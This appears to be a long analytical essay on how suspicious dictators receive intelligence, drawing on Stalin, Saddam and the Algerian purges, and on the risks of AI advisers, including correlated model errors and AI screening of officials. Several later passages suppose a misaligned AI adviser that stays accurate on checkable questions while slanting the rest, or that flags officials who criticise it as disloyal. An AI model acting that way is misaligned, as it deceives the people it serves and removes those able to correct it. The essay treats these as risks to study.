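On 2 April 2003, two weeks into the Iraq War, Raad Hamdani, who commanded a Republican Guard corps south of Baghdad, contradicted the official view. By his account, his superiors told him that the American advance from the south was a feint and that the main attack would come from Jordan, in the west. Hamdani answered that the Americans were about to break through near Karbala, south-west of the capital. Saddam's son Qusay overruled him, and American troops crossed the Euphrates that day.

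Much of this testimony comes from prisoners who had good reason to blame Saddam Hussein after his fall and to credit themselves with foresight. The recordings also show that his advisers sometimes disagreed with him. His concern about internal threats was based on experience. Rebels seized most of Iraq's provinces after his defeat in Kuwait in 1991, and in 2003 he left bridges standing partly so that he could send troops south against another revolt. But the fear that protected him from revolt also distorted what he heard about external threats.

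### Stalin and the warnings of 1941

Germany attacked the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 and caught its army unprepared. In *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973), the historian Barton Whaley listed 84 warnings or clues that had reached the Soviet government beforehand. They came from two main Soviet services, military intelligence and the security police (then called the NKGB), and from diplomats, border troops and foreign governments.

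Some Soviet sources in Germany were very good. In December 1940 a military intelligence agent reported from Berlin that Hitler had ordered preparations for war with the Soviet Union. The NKGB had two informants in German ministries, Arvid Harnack and the air ministry officer Harro Schulze-Boysen. Separate agents of two services therefore pointed to the same conclusion, which is what a ruler hopes for when he keeps more than one service.

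Fear distorted the next stage, the analysis of the intelligence. On 20 March 1941 Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, sent Stalin a report that described possible German lines of attack quite accurately but concluded that Germany would most likely attack only after it had beaten Britain or made peace with it. He dismissed documents pointing to war that spring as disinformation from British or perhaps German intelligence. Several of his predecessors had died in the purges. According to the historian Viktor Anfilov, Golikov admitted in the 1960s that he had feared Stalin and had fitted his conclusions to Stalin's beliefs.

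The NKGB was less cautious. In mid-June it forwarded a report from Schulze-Boysen that Germany had completed its preparations and could strike at any time. Stalin wrote an obscenity on it and told Vsevolod Merkulov, the NKGB's chief, that the agent was a "disinformer", not a source. Here the agent and the rival service had both done their jobs, but Stalin rejected their warning.

Stalin had reasons to doubt the warnings of a German attack. Informants had named several dates for it, and some had passed without an attack. He didn't think Hitler would start a second war before finishing the first. Britain was fighting almost alone and badly wanted the Soviet Union as an ally, so Churchill had a motive to send his April warning whether or not it was true. German intelligence was also sending reassuring reports through Orests Berlings, a Latvian journalist in Berlin whom the NKGB believed to be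 its own agent.

In principle, Stalin had what Krishna and Morgan recommend: advice from parties with opposite interests. He also judged the direction of Britain's bias correctly, but he mistakenly applied the same discount to agents who had no stake in Britain's survival. He suspected that the warnings came from a common source, British disinformation, in which case many reports would be little more informative than one. In fact the warnings were largely independent, so he should have given their agreement a lot of weight.

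Stalin read raw reports himself, and no office existed to combine the two services' evidence, judge it and correct him. Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the general staff, later complained that much of the intelligence never reached him. Stalin's system brought its ruler more of the truth than Saddam's did, but it failed at a later stage, when Stalin, the only person allowed to see everything, judged the reports.

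### Consulting several AI systems

A ruler could apply the same method to AI by putting every important question to two or three systems. He gains less if they tend to be wrong about the same things.

Let *p* be the share of questions that each system gets wrong, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the systems always fail together. The chance that both are wrong on the same question is

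*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If two systems are each wrong 20 percent of the time, both are wrong on 4 percent of questions when their errors are independent, and on 12 percent when the correlation between their errors is 0.5. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers always match, so the ruler sees the systems agree.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | First system's errors that the second exposes | Chance that an answer both give is wrong |
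|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 16% | 18% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 20% |

If two reports have a correlation of 0.8, a ruler who gets the same answer from both is hardly better informed than if he had read only one. He may be worse off in practice, because he feels surer of the answer.

Researchers have measured such correlations in several ways, and the results show that a ruler who buys from two suppliers can't be sure of getting two independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models had more closely related errors. Models with shared characteristics also failed together more, but some resemblances had no obvious explanation. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99 percent of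 the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

Forecasting is closer to what a ruler would want from an adviser. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data made no real difference. The correlation can't be used directly in the formula above, because it reflects the size and direction of forecasting errors, while the formula applies to answers that are either right or wrong. It still suggests that consulting three of these systems protects a ruler less against shared errors than consulting three people.

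*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested majority voting among fifteen models. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. The majority was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so on about 14 percent of the questions some model had the correct answer but the majority did not. The test may explain some of the shared errors, since people who write multiple-choice questions try to make one wrong option tempting, and human candidates fall for it too.

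*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the number of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. Unlike a count of the cases in which both are wrong, this measure accounts for how often one model corrects the other. For the two systems in the table, it is 11 percent when errors are independent and 43 percent when the correlation is 0.5. A ruler's staff could calculate it from questions whose answers they already know.

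All these studies measure unintentional mistakes. They don't test whether misaligned systems from different developers would steer a ruler in the same direction, and shared mistakes don't prove shared aims. Still, comparing advisers helps a ruler only if the systems differ in ways that matter, and the differences measured so far are small. Stalin wrongly treated independent sources as one. A ruler with three AI advisers is more likely to make the opposite mistake and assume they are more independent than they are.

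### An adviser whose aims are unknown

Krishna and Morgan assume that the decision-maker knows which way each expert is biased, but a dictator may not know whether his AI adviser is biased at all. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies this problem using the example of a doctor who asks an AI which patients need a risky treatment. The AI's objective is either identical to the doctor's or exactly opposed to it.

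The same numbers apply to a ruler with 100 frontier posts. He knows from past records that 40 of them need more troops, but not which ones. He gains 1 point for each post he reinforces that needs troops, loses 1 for each he reinforces that doesn't, and scores 0 for each he leaves alone. Without advice, his best choice is to reinforce none.

He now gives the AI one more fact about each post, which divides the posts into groups of 40 and 60. In the best case, the 40 are exactly the posts that need troops, the AI reports this, and he gains 40. In the worst case, the AI reports that none of the 40 need troops and that two-thirds of the 60 do. That also totals 40 posts, so the report agrees with his records. He reinforces all 60, none of which needed it, and loses 60. Checking advice against known totals is therefore a weak safeguard.

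The ruler can control how much the AI is able to influence. Fudenberg and Liang show that a cautious decision-maker should reveal only facts that pick out small groups and leave everyone else in one group. If a quarter of the posts needed troops, and the AI could distinguish only one post in a hundred from the rest, it could misdirect him about at most that one post, but it could also help him with only that one. In the earlier example, a ruler choosing between giving the fact and withholding it should give it only if he puts more than 60 percent of the weight on the good case.

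Suspicious rulers already tell each of their human advisers only part of the story. This habit probably carries over to AI better than their others, because it limits the damage an adviser can do even if the ruler detects nothing wrong. But the ruler has the AI so that it can read everything for him, and it can't do that if he shows it only one file in a hundred.

The model also assumes that the ruler's past records are true. If frightened officials wrote those records, as in China during the Great Leap Forward, he has no reliable total to check anything against.

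Chen and colleagues (2024), whose work Fudenberg and Liang discuss, propose secret testing instead. The ruler would mix test questions with real ones without revealing which were which. In their model, an AI with an imperfect memory that faces enough tests either gives itself away or behaves well throughout. The ruler would need people who could write convincing tests and knew the right answers.

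### Human services as a check on one system

Officials who examine an AI's advice are likely to make different mistakes from the AI and to have different interests. An intelligence service that loses the ruler's attention and part of its budget to an AI wants to show that the AI is wrong. The ruler knows this, so he can discount the service's complaints and take its agreement seriously. This resembles the case of the hawk and the dove, and it supports Harari's critics better than adding any number of AI systems would.

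A rival intelligence service can help protect a ruler from capture by an AI adviser only if it reaches its own view of the facts and is willing to contradict a system the ruler is known to like. Golikov's conclusions are an example of a service deferring to a ruler's known opinion when dissent is dangerous.

Rival services might all adopt the same AI system. Each has too many intercepts and reports to read and wants the best tool available, and the government may buy one for everybody. The services would still compete for money and favour and watch one another for signs of a plot, so the arrangement would look as effective against coups as before.

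Competition between intelligence services would lose most of its value as a check on information if the services shared an AI system. Suppose three services are each wrong on 20 percent of questions. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together on 0.8 percent. Now suppose half of each service's errors come from a shared system that misleads all three on the same 10 percent of questions. All three are then wrong together on about 10 percent, but each is still wrong on 20 percent, so none looks less reliable than before. The ruler would take their agreement as strong evidence, because the reports would come in different styles from chiefs who detest one another.

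Intelligence services made this kind of mistake long before they had AI. Before the invasion of Iraq, the American government believed that Saddam had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The claim rested largely on a story invented by one Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, whose statements circulated in nearly a hundred separate reports. It took a commission of inquiry to show publicly how much had depended on him, and a dictator is unlikely to appoint one.

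A ruler could forbid one service from using the system, so that at least one report came from people who had read the original material. That service would be slower and cover less. Its rivals would point this out, and after a year or two of receiving its reports last, he might well let it use the system too.

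## How a ruler's suspicion can be used to steer him

A ruler who fears betrayal usually depends on someone else to tell him who is planning it. If he removes the people this person accuses, the accuser gains a share of his power over appointments. Sejanus and Eusebius both gained influence this way over emperors who trusted almost nobody else.

Harari's critics have a point that a suspicious ruler is hard to win over with praise or promises, but he is easy to convince that somebody else is a traitor, because he already half believes it. An accuser also needs less trust than a favourite does, since a ruler who is unsure about an accusation may still act on it to be safe.

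### From accusation to dependence

An accuser can build influence in stages, and then repeat them:

1. He learns whom the ruler fears.
2. He supplies evidence against those people, and against others whom he wants out of the way himself.
3. The ruler removes them.
4. With fewer people left to inform him, the ruler depends more on the accuser.

It is usually easy to tell whom a ruler fears, because his speeches, past purges and the reports he asks for show it. An accuser can exploit that fear with true evidence. If he exposes a few real traitors, he looks reliable, and the ruler is more likely to believe his other accusations.

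The removals also make later accusations safer for the accuser. Suppose ten people around the ruler could contradict the accuser, and each has a 20 percent chance of noticing a particular false claim and speaking up. The chance that at least one speaks up is 89 percent. If the ruler removes five of them, it falls to 67 percent. If the removals also make each of the remaining five half as likely to speak up, out of fear, it falls to 41 percent.

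An accuser can exploit only fears that the ruler already has or could easily acquire. Stalin believed many false accusations against his own officers but rejected accurate warnings of the German attack in 1941. Accusations are also better suited to removing people than to winning support for a policy, though removing the policy's opponents, such as generals who oppose a war, may make winning support unnecessary.

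### Why most of the accused are loyal

Suppose a government has 1,000 senior officials, of whom 10 are plotting against the ruler. A source, human or machine, flags 90 percent of the plotters and 5 percent of the loyal officials. It flags 9 plotters and about 49 of the 990 loyal officials. Only 15 percent of these 58 people are guilty, even though the source classifies 95 percent of all officials correctly.

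In general, if *π* is the share of officials who are plotting, *h* the share of plotters that the source flags and *f* the share of loyal officials that it flags, the chance that a flagged official is guilty is

*hπ* / (*hπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

Most of the officials named as plotters will be loyal. Loyal officials greatly outnumber plotters, so wrongly naming a small share of them produces more names than correctly naming most of the plotters.

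A ruler who understands this may still remove all 58. Let *L* be what he loses by leaving a plotter in place, and *C* what he loses by removing a loyal official. Removing an official makes sense to him whenever the chance of guilt is above *C*/(*C* + *L*). If *L* is ten times *C*, he removes anyone whose chance of guilt is above about 9 percent.

An excessively suspicious ruler also misjudges how likely an accusation is to be true. If he thinks that 100 of the 1,000 officials are plotting, he expects the source to flag 90 plotters and 45 loyal officials, so he gives each accusation a 67 percent chance of being true. When the source flags only 58 people rather than the 135 he expected, he should wonder whether there are fewer plotters than he thought, but he may conclude instead that the source isn't trying hard enough.

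So far the accuser has made only honest mistakes. Now suppose he wants to get rid of five loyal officials who keep contradicting him. He flags them and leaves out five other loyal officials he would have flagged by mistake. The list still has 58 names, 9 of them guilty. Even if the ruler later learned the truth about everyone, he would find the same error rate as before, but he would have lost the five people best able to correct the accuser.

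### Stalin, Yezhov and the Great Terror

In the Great Terror of 1937–38, the NKVD under Nikolai Yezhov shot more than 680,000 people. Most were ordinary citizens, whom the police condemned in batches under regional quotas. The police also arrested over half of the army's high-ranking officers, according to the Harris School of Public Policy's *Professor Konstantin Sonin Sheds Light on Purges During Joseph Stalin's Great Terror* (2025).

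Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2007), in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, explain why a rational dictator might kill people who are no threat to him. In their model, a share *α* of the population are enemies, and the dictator risks a revolt if that share is above a limit, *θ*. His police classify each person correctly with probability *ρ*. The share of real enemies among the people they label as enemies, *s*, follows from the formula above, with *h* = *ρ* and *f* = 1 − *ρ*. To bring the share of enemies down to the limit, he has to remove a fraction of the population equal to

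(*α* − *θ*) / (*s* − *θ*).

The following figures are invented, and assume that he can tolerate 5 percent:

| Share of enemies, as the dictator believes | Accuracy of the police | Share of the population he removes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 11% |
| 10% | 70% | 32% |
| 15% | 90% | 18% |

With the less accurate police, about four in five of the people he removes are loyal. He knows this but can't tell which ones. The published version of the paper, *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (2011), concludes that a dictator with poor information will knowingly kill people who are not his enemies.

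The model assumes that the dictator knows how many enemies he has and how accurate his police are. In practice, he learns much of this from the police. If they convince him that 15 percent of the population are enemies instead of 10 percent, the number of people he removes rises by more than half.

Stalin told party members that the purge would achieve its goal even if only 5 percent of the people it killed were enemies. Under the rule for removal given earlier, this implies that missing an enemy is 19 times as bad as killing an innocent person. Yezhov told his officers it was "better that ten innocent people should suffer than one spy get away", which implies a ratio of ten.

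Historians disagree about whether the people who supplied the accusations influenced Stalin or only served him. In *The Great Fear* (2016), James Harris argues that Soviet leaders came to hugely exaggerate the threat of conspiracy and invasion, and attacked enemies who were mostly of their own making. For years Stalin believed that coalitions of capitalist states were about to invade, although no such threat existed until the late 1930s. According to a review by Kuromiya (2017), Harris thinks that Stalin sincerely believed his intelligence reports. Harris also thinks that when Stalin turned on his secret police near the end of the Terror, he had come to believe that enemy agents inside it were misleading him.

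If Harris is right, accusations can steer a ruler without anyone planning it. The ruler orders his police to find conspiracies, and they report some. He then becomes more afraid and orders them to look harder. Kuromiya rejects this account and calls Harris's book an apologia. He asks who created and managed the intelligence system that supposedly misled Stalin. He also objects that Harris takes Soviet documents at face value, even though many of the intelligence files in Moscow are still closed.

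The historian J. Arch Getty suggests that Yezhov had his own agenda in 1937 and promoted it by preparing dossiers and pushing certain investigations. Harrison (2016) disputes this in *Fact and Fantasy in Soviet Records*. He writes that investigators did invent evidence, but only to confirm what Stalin already believed, for example that enemies inside the party were working with foreign powers. Stalin had also taught them that missing evidence proved little, because experienced conspirators leave no documents.

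Harrison describes how Stalin kept control of his investigators. He gave them modest staff and funds, divided them into smaller specialised agencies as their numbers grew, and didn't let them criticise policy or frame his choices. They could give him facts, but only he could interpret them, a practice that outlasted him. Vadim Bakatin, who took over the KGB in 1991, was surprised that a mass of almost unprocessed facts arrived on his desk every day.

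Harrison makes a strong case that Stalin decided what kinds of enemy his secret police, the NKVD, would find, but they still had a good deal of choice over which people to target. The order that began the largest operation, in July 1937, set limits totaling 268,950 executions and prison sentences. The Politburo, which Stalin now controlled completely, approved another 183,750. The NKVD approved 300,615 on its own authority, about 40 percent of the total. Gregory and colleagues can't tell whether these approvals came from the NKVD's leaders or its regional offices, and they assume that Stalin encouraged the increases.

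Regional police chiefs asked for high limits on the number of victims. The chief in Western Siberia said he could manage 10,924 in the most severe category, and Moscow allowed him 5,000. In the Perm region, the police arrested 4,142 people in an operation against Germans, but only 390 of them were German.

Stalin supervised the cases of senior people more closely. He met Yezhov fifteen times in July 1937 and gave up his usual long holiday in the south to follow the operations. The Terror is therefore good evidence that accusers gained power over ordinary citizens and minor officials, but weaker evidence that they chose which of Stalin's own colleagues were purged.

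Yezhov's career also shows how easily a ruler can discard an accuser. He had replaced Genrikh Yagoda in September 1936, after Stalin complained that the police were four years late in exposing conspirators. In August 1938 Stalin gave Yezhov a new deputy, Lavrenty Beria. In November a decree ended the mass operations, and Yezhov resigned within days. The police arrested him in April 1939, and the state executed him in February 1940. Yezhov told his interrogators that he had kept Stalin informed, but his former deputy, Mikhail Frinovsky, testified that Yezhov had deceived the party. Gregory and colleagues point out that the 300,000 sentences without Politburo approval made it easier for Stalin to blame Yezhov for the excesses.

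Stalin was able to remove Yezhov, which counts against the idea that Yezhov had captured him. But removing an accuser doesn't restore the people he accused or end the ruler's need for accusations. If Harris is right about Stalin's reasons, Stalin concluded that there was one more conspiracy, inside the police, rather than that the police had invented conspiracies. Beria took Yezhov's place and still held high office when Stalin died in 1953.

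### The Algerian purges of 1958–59

An accuser can steer a leader without working for him. During Algeria's war of independence from France, Colonel Amirouche Aït Hamouda commanded the National Liberation Army's forces in Wilaya III, a military district centred on the mountains of Kabylia. In 1958 he became convinced that many of his own people were French agents. Alistair Horne writes in *A Savage War of Peace* (1977) that a French intelligence officer, Captain Paul-Alain Léger, had encouraged this belief by letting false evidence reach the guerrillas.

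Amirouche's interrogators tortured suspects into naming others, and the purge spread. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred to several thousand. Many of the dead were educated recruits whom the movement badly needed. The affair became known as the *bleuite*, after the blue overalls of the Algerians who had changed sides and worked for Léger.

Historians give different weight to the French deception. An article in Arabic, *The French Colonial Psychological War and Its Repercussions on the Algerian Revolution* (2021), treats the affair as psychological warfare. Another, whose title translates as *Colonial Plans to Infiltrate the Liberation Revolution* (2018), says that the French actually planted spies in the army and that Amirouche eliminated the plot. Ageron's *Complots et purges dans l'armée de libération algérienne (1958-1961)* (1998) examines purges in each of the army's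 districts. He blames the purges on spy mania, fear of betrayal and sectarianism, and finds that they often decimated the officers and demoralised the men.

Ageron's explanation is compatible with a French deception, because false evidence works best on people who are already afraid. Amirouche had good reason for some suspicion, since the French did recruit Algerians as agents. His mistake was to accept evidence that could not distinguish the guilty from the innocent. Suppose torture makes 95 percent of guilty suspects and 90 percent of innocent ones confess. If interrogators torture the 58 officials in the earlier example, 16 percent of those who confess will be guilty, hardly more than the 15 percent of the whole group who are. The interrogators are still likely to feel much surer, and each confession can supply new names.

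The French therefore did Amirouche's forces great harm without his trust or any access to him. But they could not control whom he purged next, because tortured prisoners gave most of the later names. To steer a ruler towards particular decisions, an accuser must be able to keep supplying him with names.

### Using AI to screen officials

Governments already use software to look for misconduct among officials. In 2019 Stephen Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* on Zero Trust, a Chinese system that compared official records in 30 counties and cities and helped to catch 8,721 government employees in offences such as embezzlement. Some counties had stopped using it, and a researcher on the project said it was not good at explaining how it reached its conclusions. A ruler could order a similar system to look for disloyalty instead of corruption.

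Any such system needs a threshold, a level of suspicion above which it flags someone. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call the choice of threshold "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A lower threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, and a higher one spares the innocent but misses more opponents. A better system can reduce both kinds of error, but the ruler still has to choose between them. With 1,000 officials and 10 plotters, and invented error rates, the choice might look like this:

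| Threshold | Plotters flagged | Loyal officials flagged | Flagged officials who are guilty | Plotters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 5 | 55% | 4 |
| Medium | 9 | 49 | 15% | 1 |
| Low | 10 | 198 | 5% | 0 |

A ruler who fears a coup above all will prefer the low threshold, which also gives the most influence to whoever can affect the results. The list would already include 198 loyal officials, so no one would notice if a few more were added.

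Anastasopoulos and Lian write about the surveillance of citizens. Their argument applies only partly to officials, because plotters, though still rare among officials, are much more common there than in a whole population. They imagine a system that is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches most of the ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. If the same system screened 1,000 officials, 10 of them plotters, about half of the people it flagged would be guilty.

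People change their behaviour when they know a system is watching them, and this problem is probably worse with officials, who know better than most citizens what the state records about them. Those with something to hide have the strongest reason to adapt. If plotters learn to avoid the signs the system looks for, and it flags 3 of them instead of 9 while wrongly flagging as many loyal officials as before, only 6 percent of its accusations are correct. Repression makes this harder to fix. A paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) argues that people who fear repression reveal less, so an AI trained on their behaviour has less useful information.

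Officials can also distort what goes into the system. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect them to hide trouble when leaders want stability and to inflate threats when leaders want vigilance. In 2022 a corruption scandal set off a run on rural banks in China's Henan province. Local officials reportedly turned depositors' covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. The restriction looked like the output of a health system, but officials had chosen its targets for political reasons.

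An AI system with aims of its own could act like the accuser who swaps five names. It would make no more mistakes than before, but some of the officials it wrongly accused would be people who question its advice. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since none of these works studies a misaligned system that screens officials. The risk is greatest when one system both briefs the ruler and judges the loyalty of the people who might contradict it.

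Anastasopoulos and Lian also describe "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens control until the damage becomes too great and then suddenly loosens it, as China did with its covid restrictions in December 2022. Stalin's decree of November 1938 was a similar reversal, and he could blame Yezhov for the purge that preceded it. A ruler could just as easily blame an AI system and switch it off, but the officials it had accused would already be gone.

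### Whether a ruler could check the accusations

A ruler seldom finds out that an accusation was false, because no plot follows whether the official he dismissed was loyal or a real plotter caught in time. He does find out about some of the plotters the system missed, because they act, so he learns from experience to lower the threshold for accusing someone. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that people tend to rely less on an algorithm after they see it make mistakes, but a ruler rarely sees the mistake when the algorithm accuses a loyal official.

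He could find out more by leaving some of the flagged officials in their posts and having them watched. If he chose 20 of the 58 at random, he would expect about 3 of them to be plotting. Watching them would let him estimate the system's error rate, provided he was willing to keep people he suspected close to him for months. It would not show him whether someone had chosen which loyal officials to put on the list.

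To discover that, he would have to look at who the innocent people were. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 officials have criticised the AI adviser. By chance alone, about 3 of them should be among the 58. If there are 12, chance is probably not the only cause. But a suspicious ruler could explain this by saying that traitors naturally attack the system that might expose them. An accuser who wanted to remove only the two or three most effective critics would also leave no unusual pattern.

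The ruler could ask the system for its reasons, but its decisions may be hard to explain. According to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, a study by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez lists this opacity, which lets decisions escape oversight, among the features that make AI systems useful to authoritarians. Even if the system gave reasons, they would help only if somebody checked them, because long records of an official's meetings, payments and messages will usually contain something that looks suspicious out of context.

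Independent evidence works better. If a second source with the same error rates judges the 58 flagged officials without knowing what the first concluded, it will flag about 11 of them, and 77 percent of those will be guilty. If it repeats the first source's conclusion in half of the cases, only 25 percent of the officials it flags will be guilty. Two AI systems that read the same personnel files may well come closer to the second result, particularly if the files contain planted or exaggerated reports.

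Courts and appeals can provide a check of this kind, and a frightened ruler may remove them. When Stalin's police were deporting better-off peasants in 1930, the police considered complaints from people who said they had been wrongly classified, and even checked their tax documents. About a third of the people they arrested that year went to prison or were executed. In 1937 the figure was 85 percent. Relatives were soon sending the state prosecutor 50,000 to 60,000 letters of protest a month, and no special commission examined them. The government had plenty of evidence that the accusations were unreliable, but it had stopped looking for errors.

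A ruler could also limit the AI as Stalin limited his investigators, letting it report documents and events but not rate anyone's loyalty. He or his staff would then have to judge each case, so he would lose much of the speed that made the system attractive. The AI would also still influence him through which facts it reported.

An AI system can't arrest anyone. Lian (2026) stresses in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that autocrats still need people to carry out repression, and that these people can shirk, disobey or defect. An official who commands armed men may therefore survive a false accusation, but an analyst who has noticed that the AI's forecasts are wrong doesn't have that protection.

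## Whether rulers treat an AI adviser as a threat

Dictators purge, rotate and spy on people who might overthrow them. An AI adviser can't take office, so a ruler may never think to use these measures against it. He could still distrust it for other reasons, such as the country it came from, the people who run it, or news of what other AI systems have done.

### What leaders have asked AI systems

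In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, wanted the heads of two investigative agencies to attend a cabinet meeting. Critics said this could undermine the agencies' independence. Lee replied by posting an answer from Gemini, Google's AI model, that supported him. *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) reports that Lee's office said he had used Gemini to check legal facts, not to make government decisions. Na Kyung-won, an opposition member of parliament, then consulted Gemini herself and received an answer that Lee's justification could threaten the agencies' political neutrality. She accused him of framing his question to get the answer he wanted.

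Before he became president, Lee said he used ChatGPT more than his aides for research and data analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. In 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion.

In a more consequential case, Donald Trump spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, during a secret White House meeting with Musk in December 2025, according to TIME's *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026). The article reports that he asked about his presidency, his legacy and how Venezuelans would react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (2026) reports that, according to an official who was there, Grok's answers described Maduro as repressive and deeply unpopular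 and predicted that many Venezuelans would celebrate. American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026, and many Venezuelans did celebrate.

The account of Grok's answer comes from one unnamed source. Antena 3's *Înainte de capturarea lui Nicolas Maduro* notes that nothing in the account shows that Grok recommended the capture. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) adds that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. News outlets differ on whether Trump left the meeting thinking Grok "ingenious" or became impressed after the celebrations had proved it right.

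Musk left Trump's administration in May 2025, and the two men quarrelled publicly soon after. If TIME's source is right, any doubts Trump still had about Musk did not stop him from discussing a possible military operation with Musk's chatbot while Musk was in the room.

Other politicians were more suspicious. On 28 October 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, two senior Democrats in the House of Representatives, wrote to Trump demanding that he preserve every official exchange with a chatbot. They wanted to know whether the companies behind the chatbots could read or keep these conversations. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records* quotes their warning about "malign influence from unknown and unaccountable third parties". They also cited an episode in July 2025 in which Grok praised Hitler, which they blamed on changes Musk had made. The White House says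 it preserves all the records the law requires.

In this case, it was the leader's opponents who distrusted the AI adviser. They could cite the Presidential Records Act of 1978, and they may control investigating committees after the next election. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, argues that the more powerful people are, the more important it is that they work within a network that holds them accountable. A personalist dictator has dismantled most of that network, so he has to be the one who distrusts the adviser.

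Dictators can easily hide their use of AI, unlike elected leaders, so a lack of public information about whether a dictator uses it is weak evidence either way. Some autocratic governments publicize their use. In June 2025 Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. The Emirates are a federation of hereditary monarchies, which differs from personalist rule, but no voters or opposition parties will question the system's advice.

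Vladimir Putin avoids computers. In 2014 he called the internet a CIA project, and his spokesman has said that Putin doesn't have a smartphone. But the organisers of his televised question session in December 2024 used GigaChat, a model made by the state-controlled bank Sberbank, to help sort the public's questions. A ruler who avoids computers can still depend on an AI system for his impression of what people are asking him.

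### An adviser that seems to have no interests

*Your Word, Comrade Browser* (2026), a commentary on the Russian state news site Vesti, mocked Trump's session with Grok. It introduced the chatbot as a new super-adviser who doesn't argue, plot, quarrel with colleagues, threaten to resign or leak secrets to American newspapers. That list includes most of what makes a ruler wary of his own staff.

Research on trust in machines suggests that many people assume machines are objective and impartial, which the communication scholar S. Shyam Sundar calls the "machine heuristic." The psychologist Jennifer Logg found that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. In other experiments, however, people have trusted algorithms less than they should.

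Distrust of people may make someone more inclined to trust an AI. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, studied how people react when software decides which online posts to remove. Participants who distrusted other people tended to view machines more favourably. Harari's critics expect a ruler's suspicion of his advisers to extend to an AI, and this finding gives some reason to doubt that, although much less is at stake in removing posts than in appointing generals.

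### Whether experience corrects misplaced trust

A ruler could trust an AI system at first and become more careful after seeing it fail. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people do this. Their participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with one right answer. They then discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each and could change their answers.

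In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In some experiments participants learned the right answer after each conversation, and in others they didn't. The fifth conversation measured how much the chatbot's record affected participants' trust.

| | Chatbot had always been right | Chatbot had always been wrong |
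|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the right answers | persuaded 67% of the time | persuaded 21% of the time |
| Participants did not learn them | persuaded 38% of the time | persuaded 48% of the time |

People who learned the right answers became much more careful with a bad adviser. Those who did not could not tell a good adviser from one that was always wrong. People relied heavily on the chatbot from the first conversation, rather than coming to trust it gradually, and only evidence of its mistakes made them rely on it less.

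A ruler learns whether the harvest failed or a city fell, but not whether a war he avoided would have gone badly. A misaligned adviser could be accurate on questions where the ruler can check its advice and slant its advice only on the others.

One group in the first experiment came close to this situation. Their chatbot had been right four times, then argued for a wrong answer in the fifth conversation. It moved their confidence an estimated 46 points towards that answer. The group had only 24 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the chatbot's good record clearly did not make them immune to a false claim.

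A suspicious ruler who reasoned well would give such a record little weight. Suppose he thinks there is a 50 percent chance that his AI adviser is steering him. An honest adviser would be right on 95 percent of the questions he can check, and one that was steering him carelessly would be right on 85 percent. Ten right answers in a row should then lower his estimate to 25 percent. But if a steering adviser is careful enough to be right on 95 percent too, ten right answers should leave his estimate at 50 percent.

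Human advisers can build up a good record in the same way, and rulers have long experience of favourites who were reliable until the stakes were high. However, when Jones and colleagues compared chatbots with human advisers, participants followed the chatbots' advice 83 percent of the time and the humans' advice 65 percent of the time. A good record also increased trust in the chatbots more than in the humans.

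General suspicion may not protect him much either. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes an experiment in which about 2,500 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty with help from an AI that researchers had set to favour one side. Their opinions moved towards that side, and warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. Jones's participants learned which particular answers were wrong, which was more useful than a warning.

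Researchers chose the AI's position in these experiments, as they do in most studies of AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, covering more than 700 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue increased it by as much as 27 percent. Tailoring messages to the individual had a smaller effect. The most effective methods worked by filling the conversation with factual claims, and they also made those claims less accurate.

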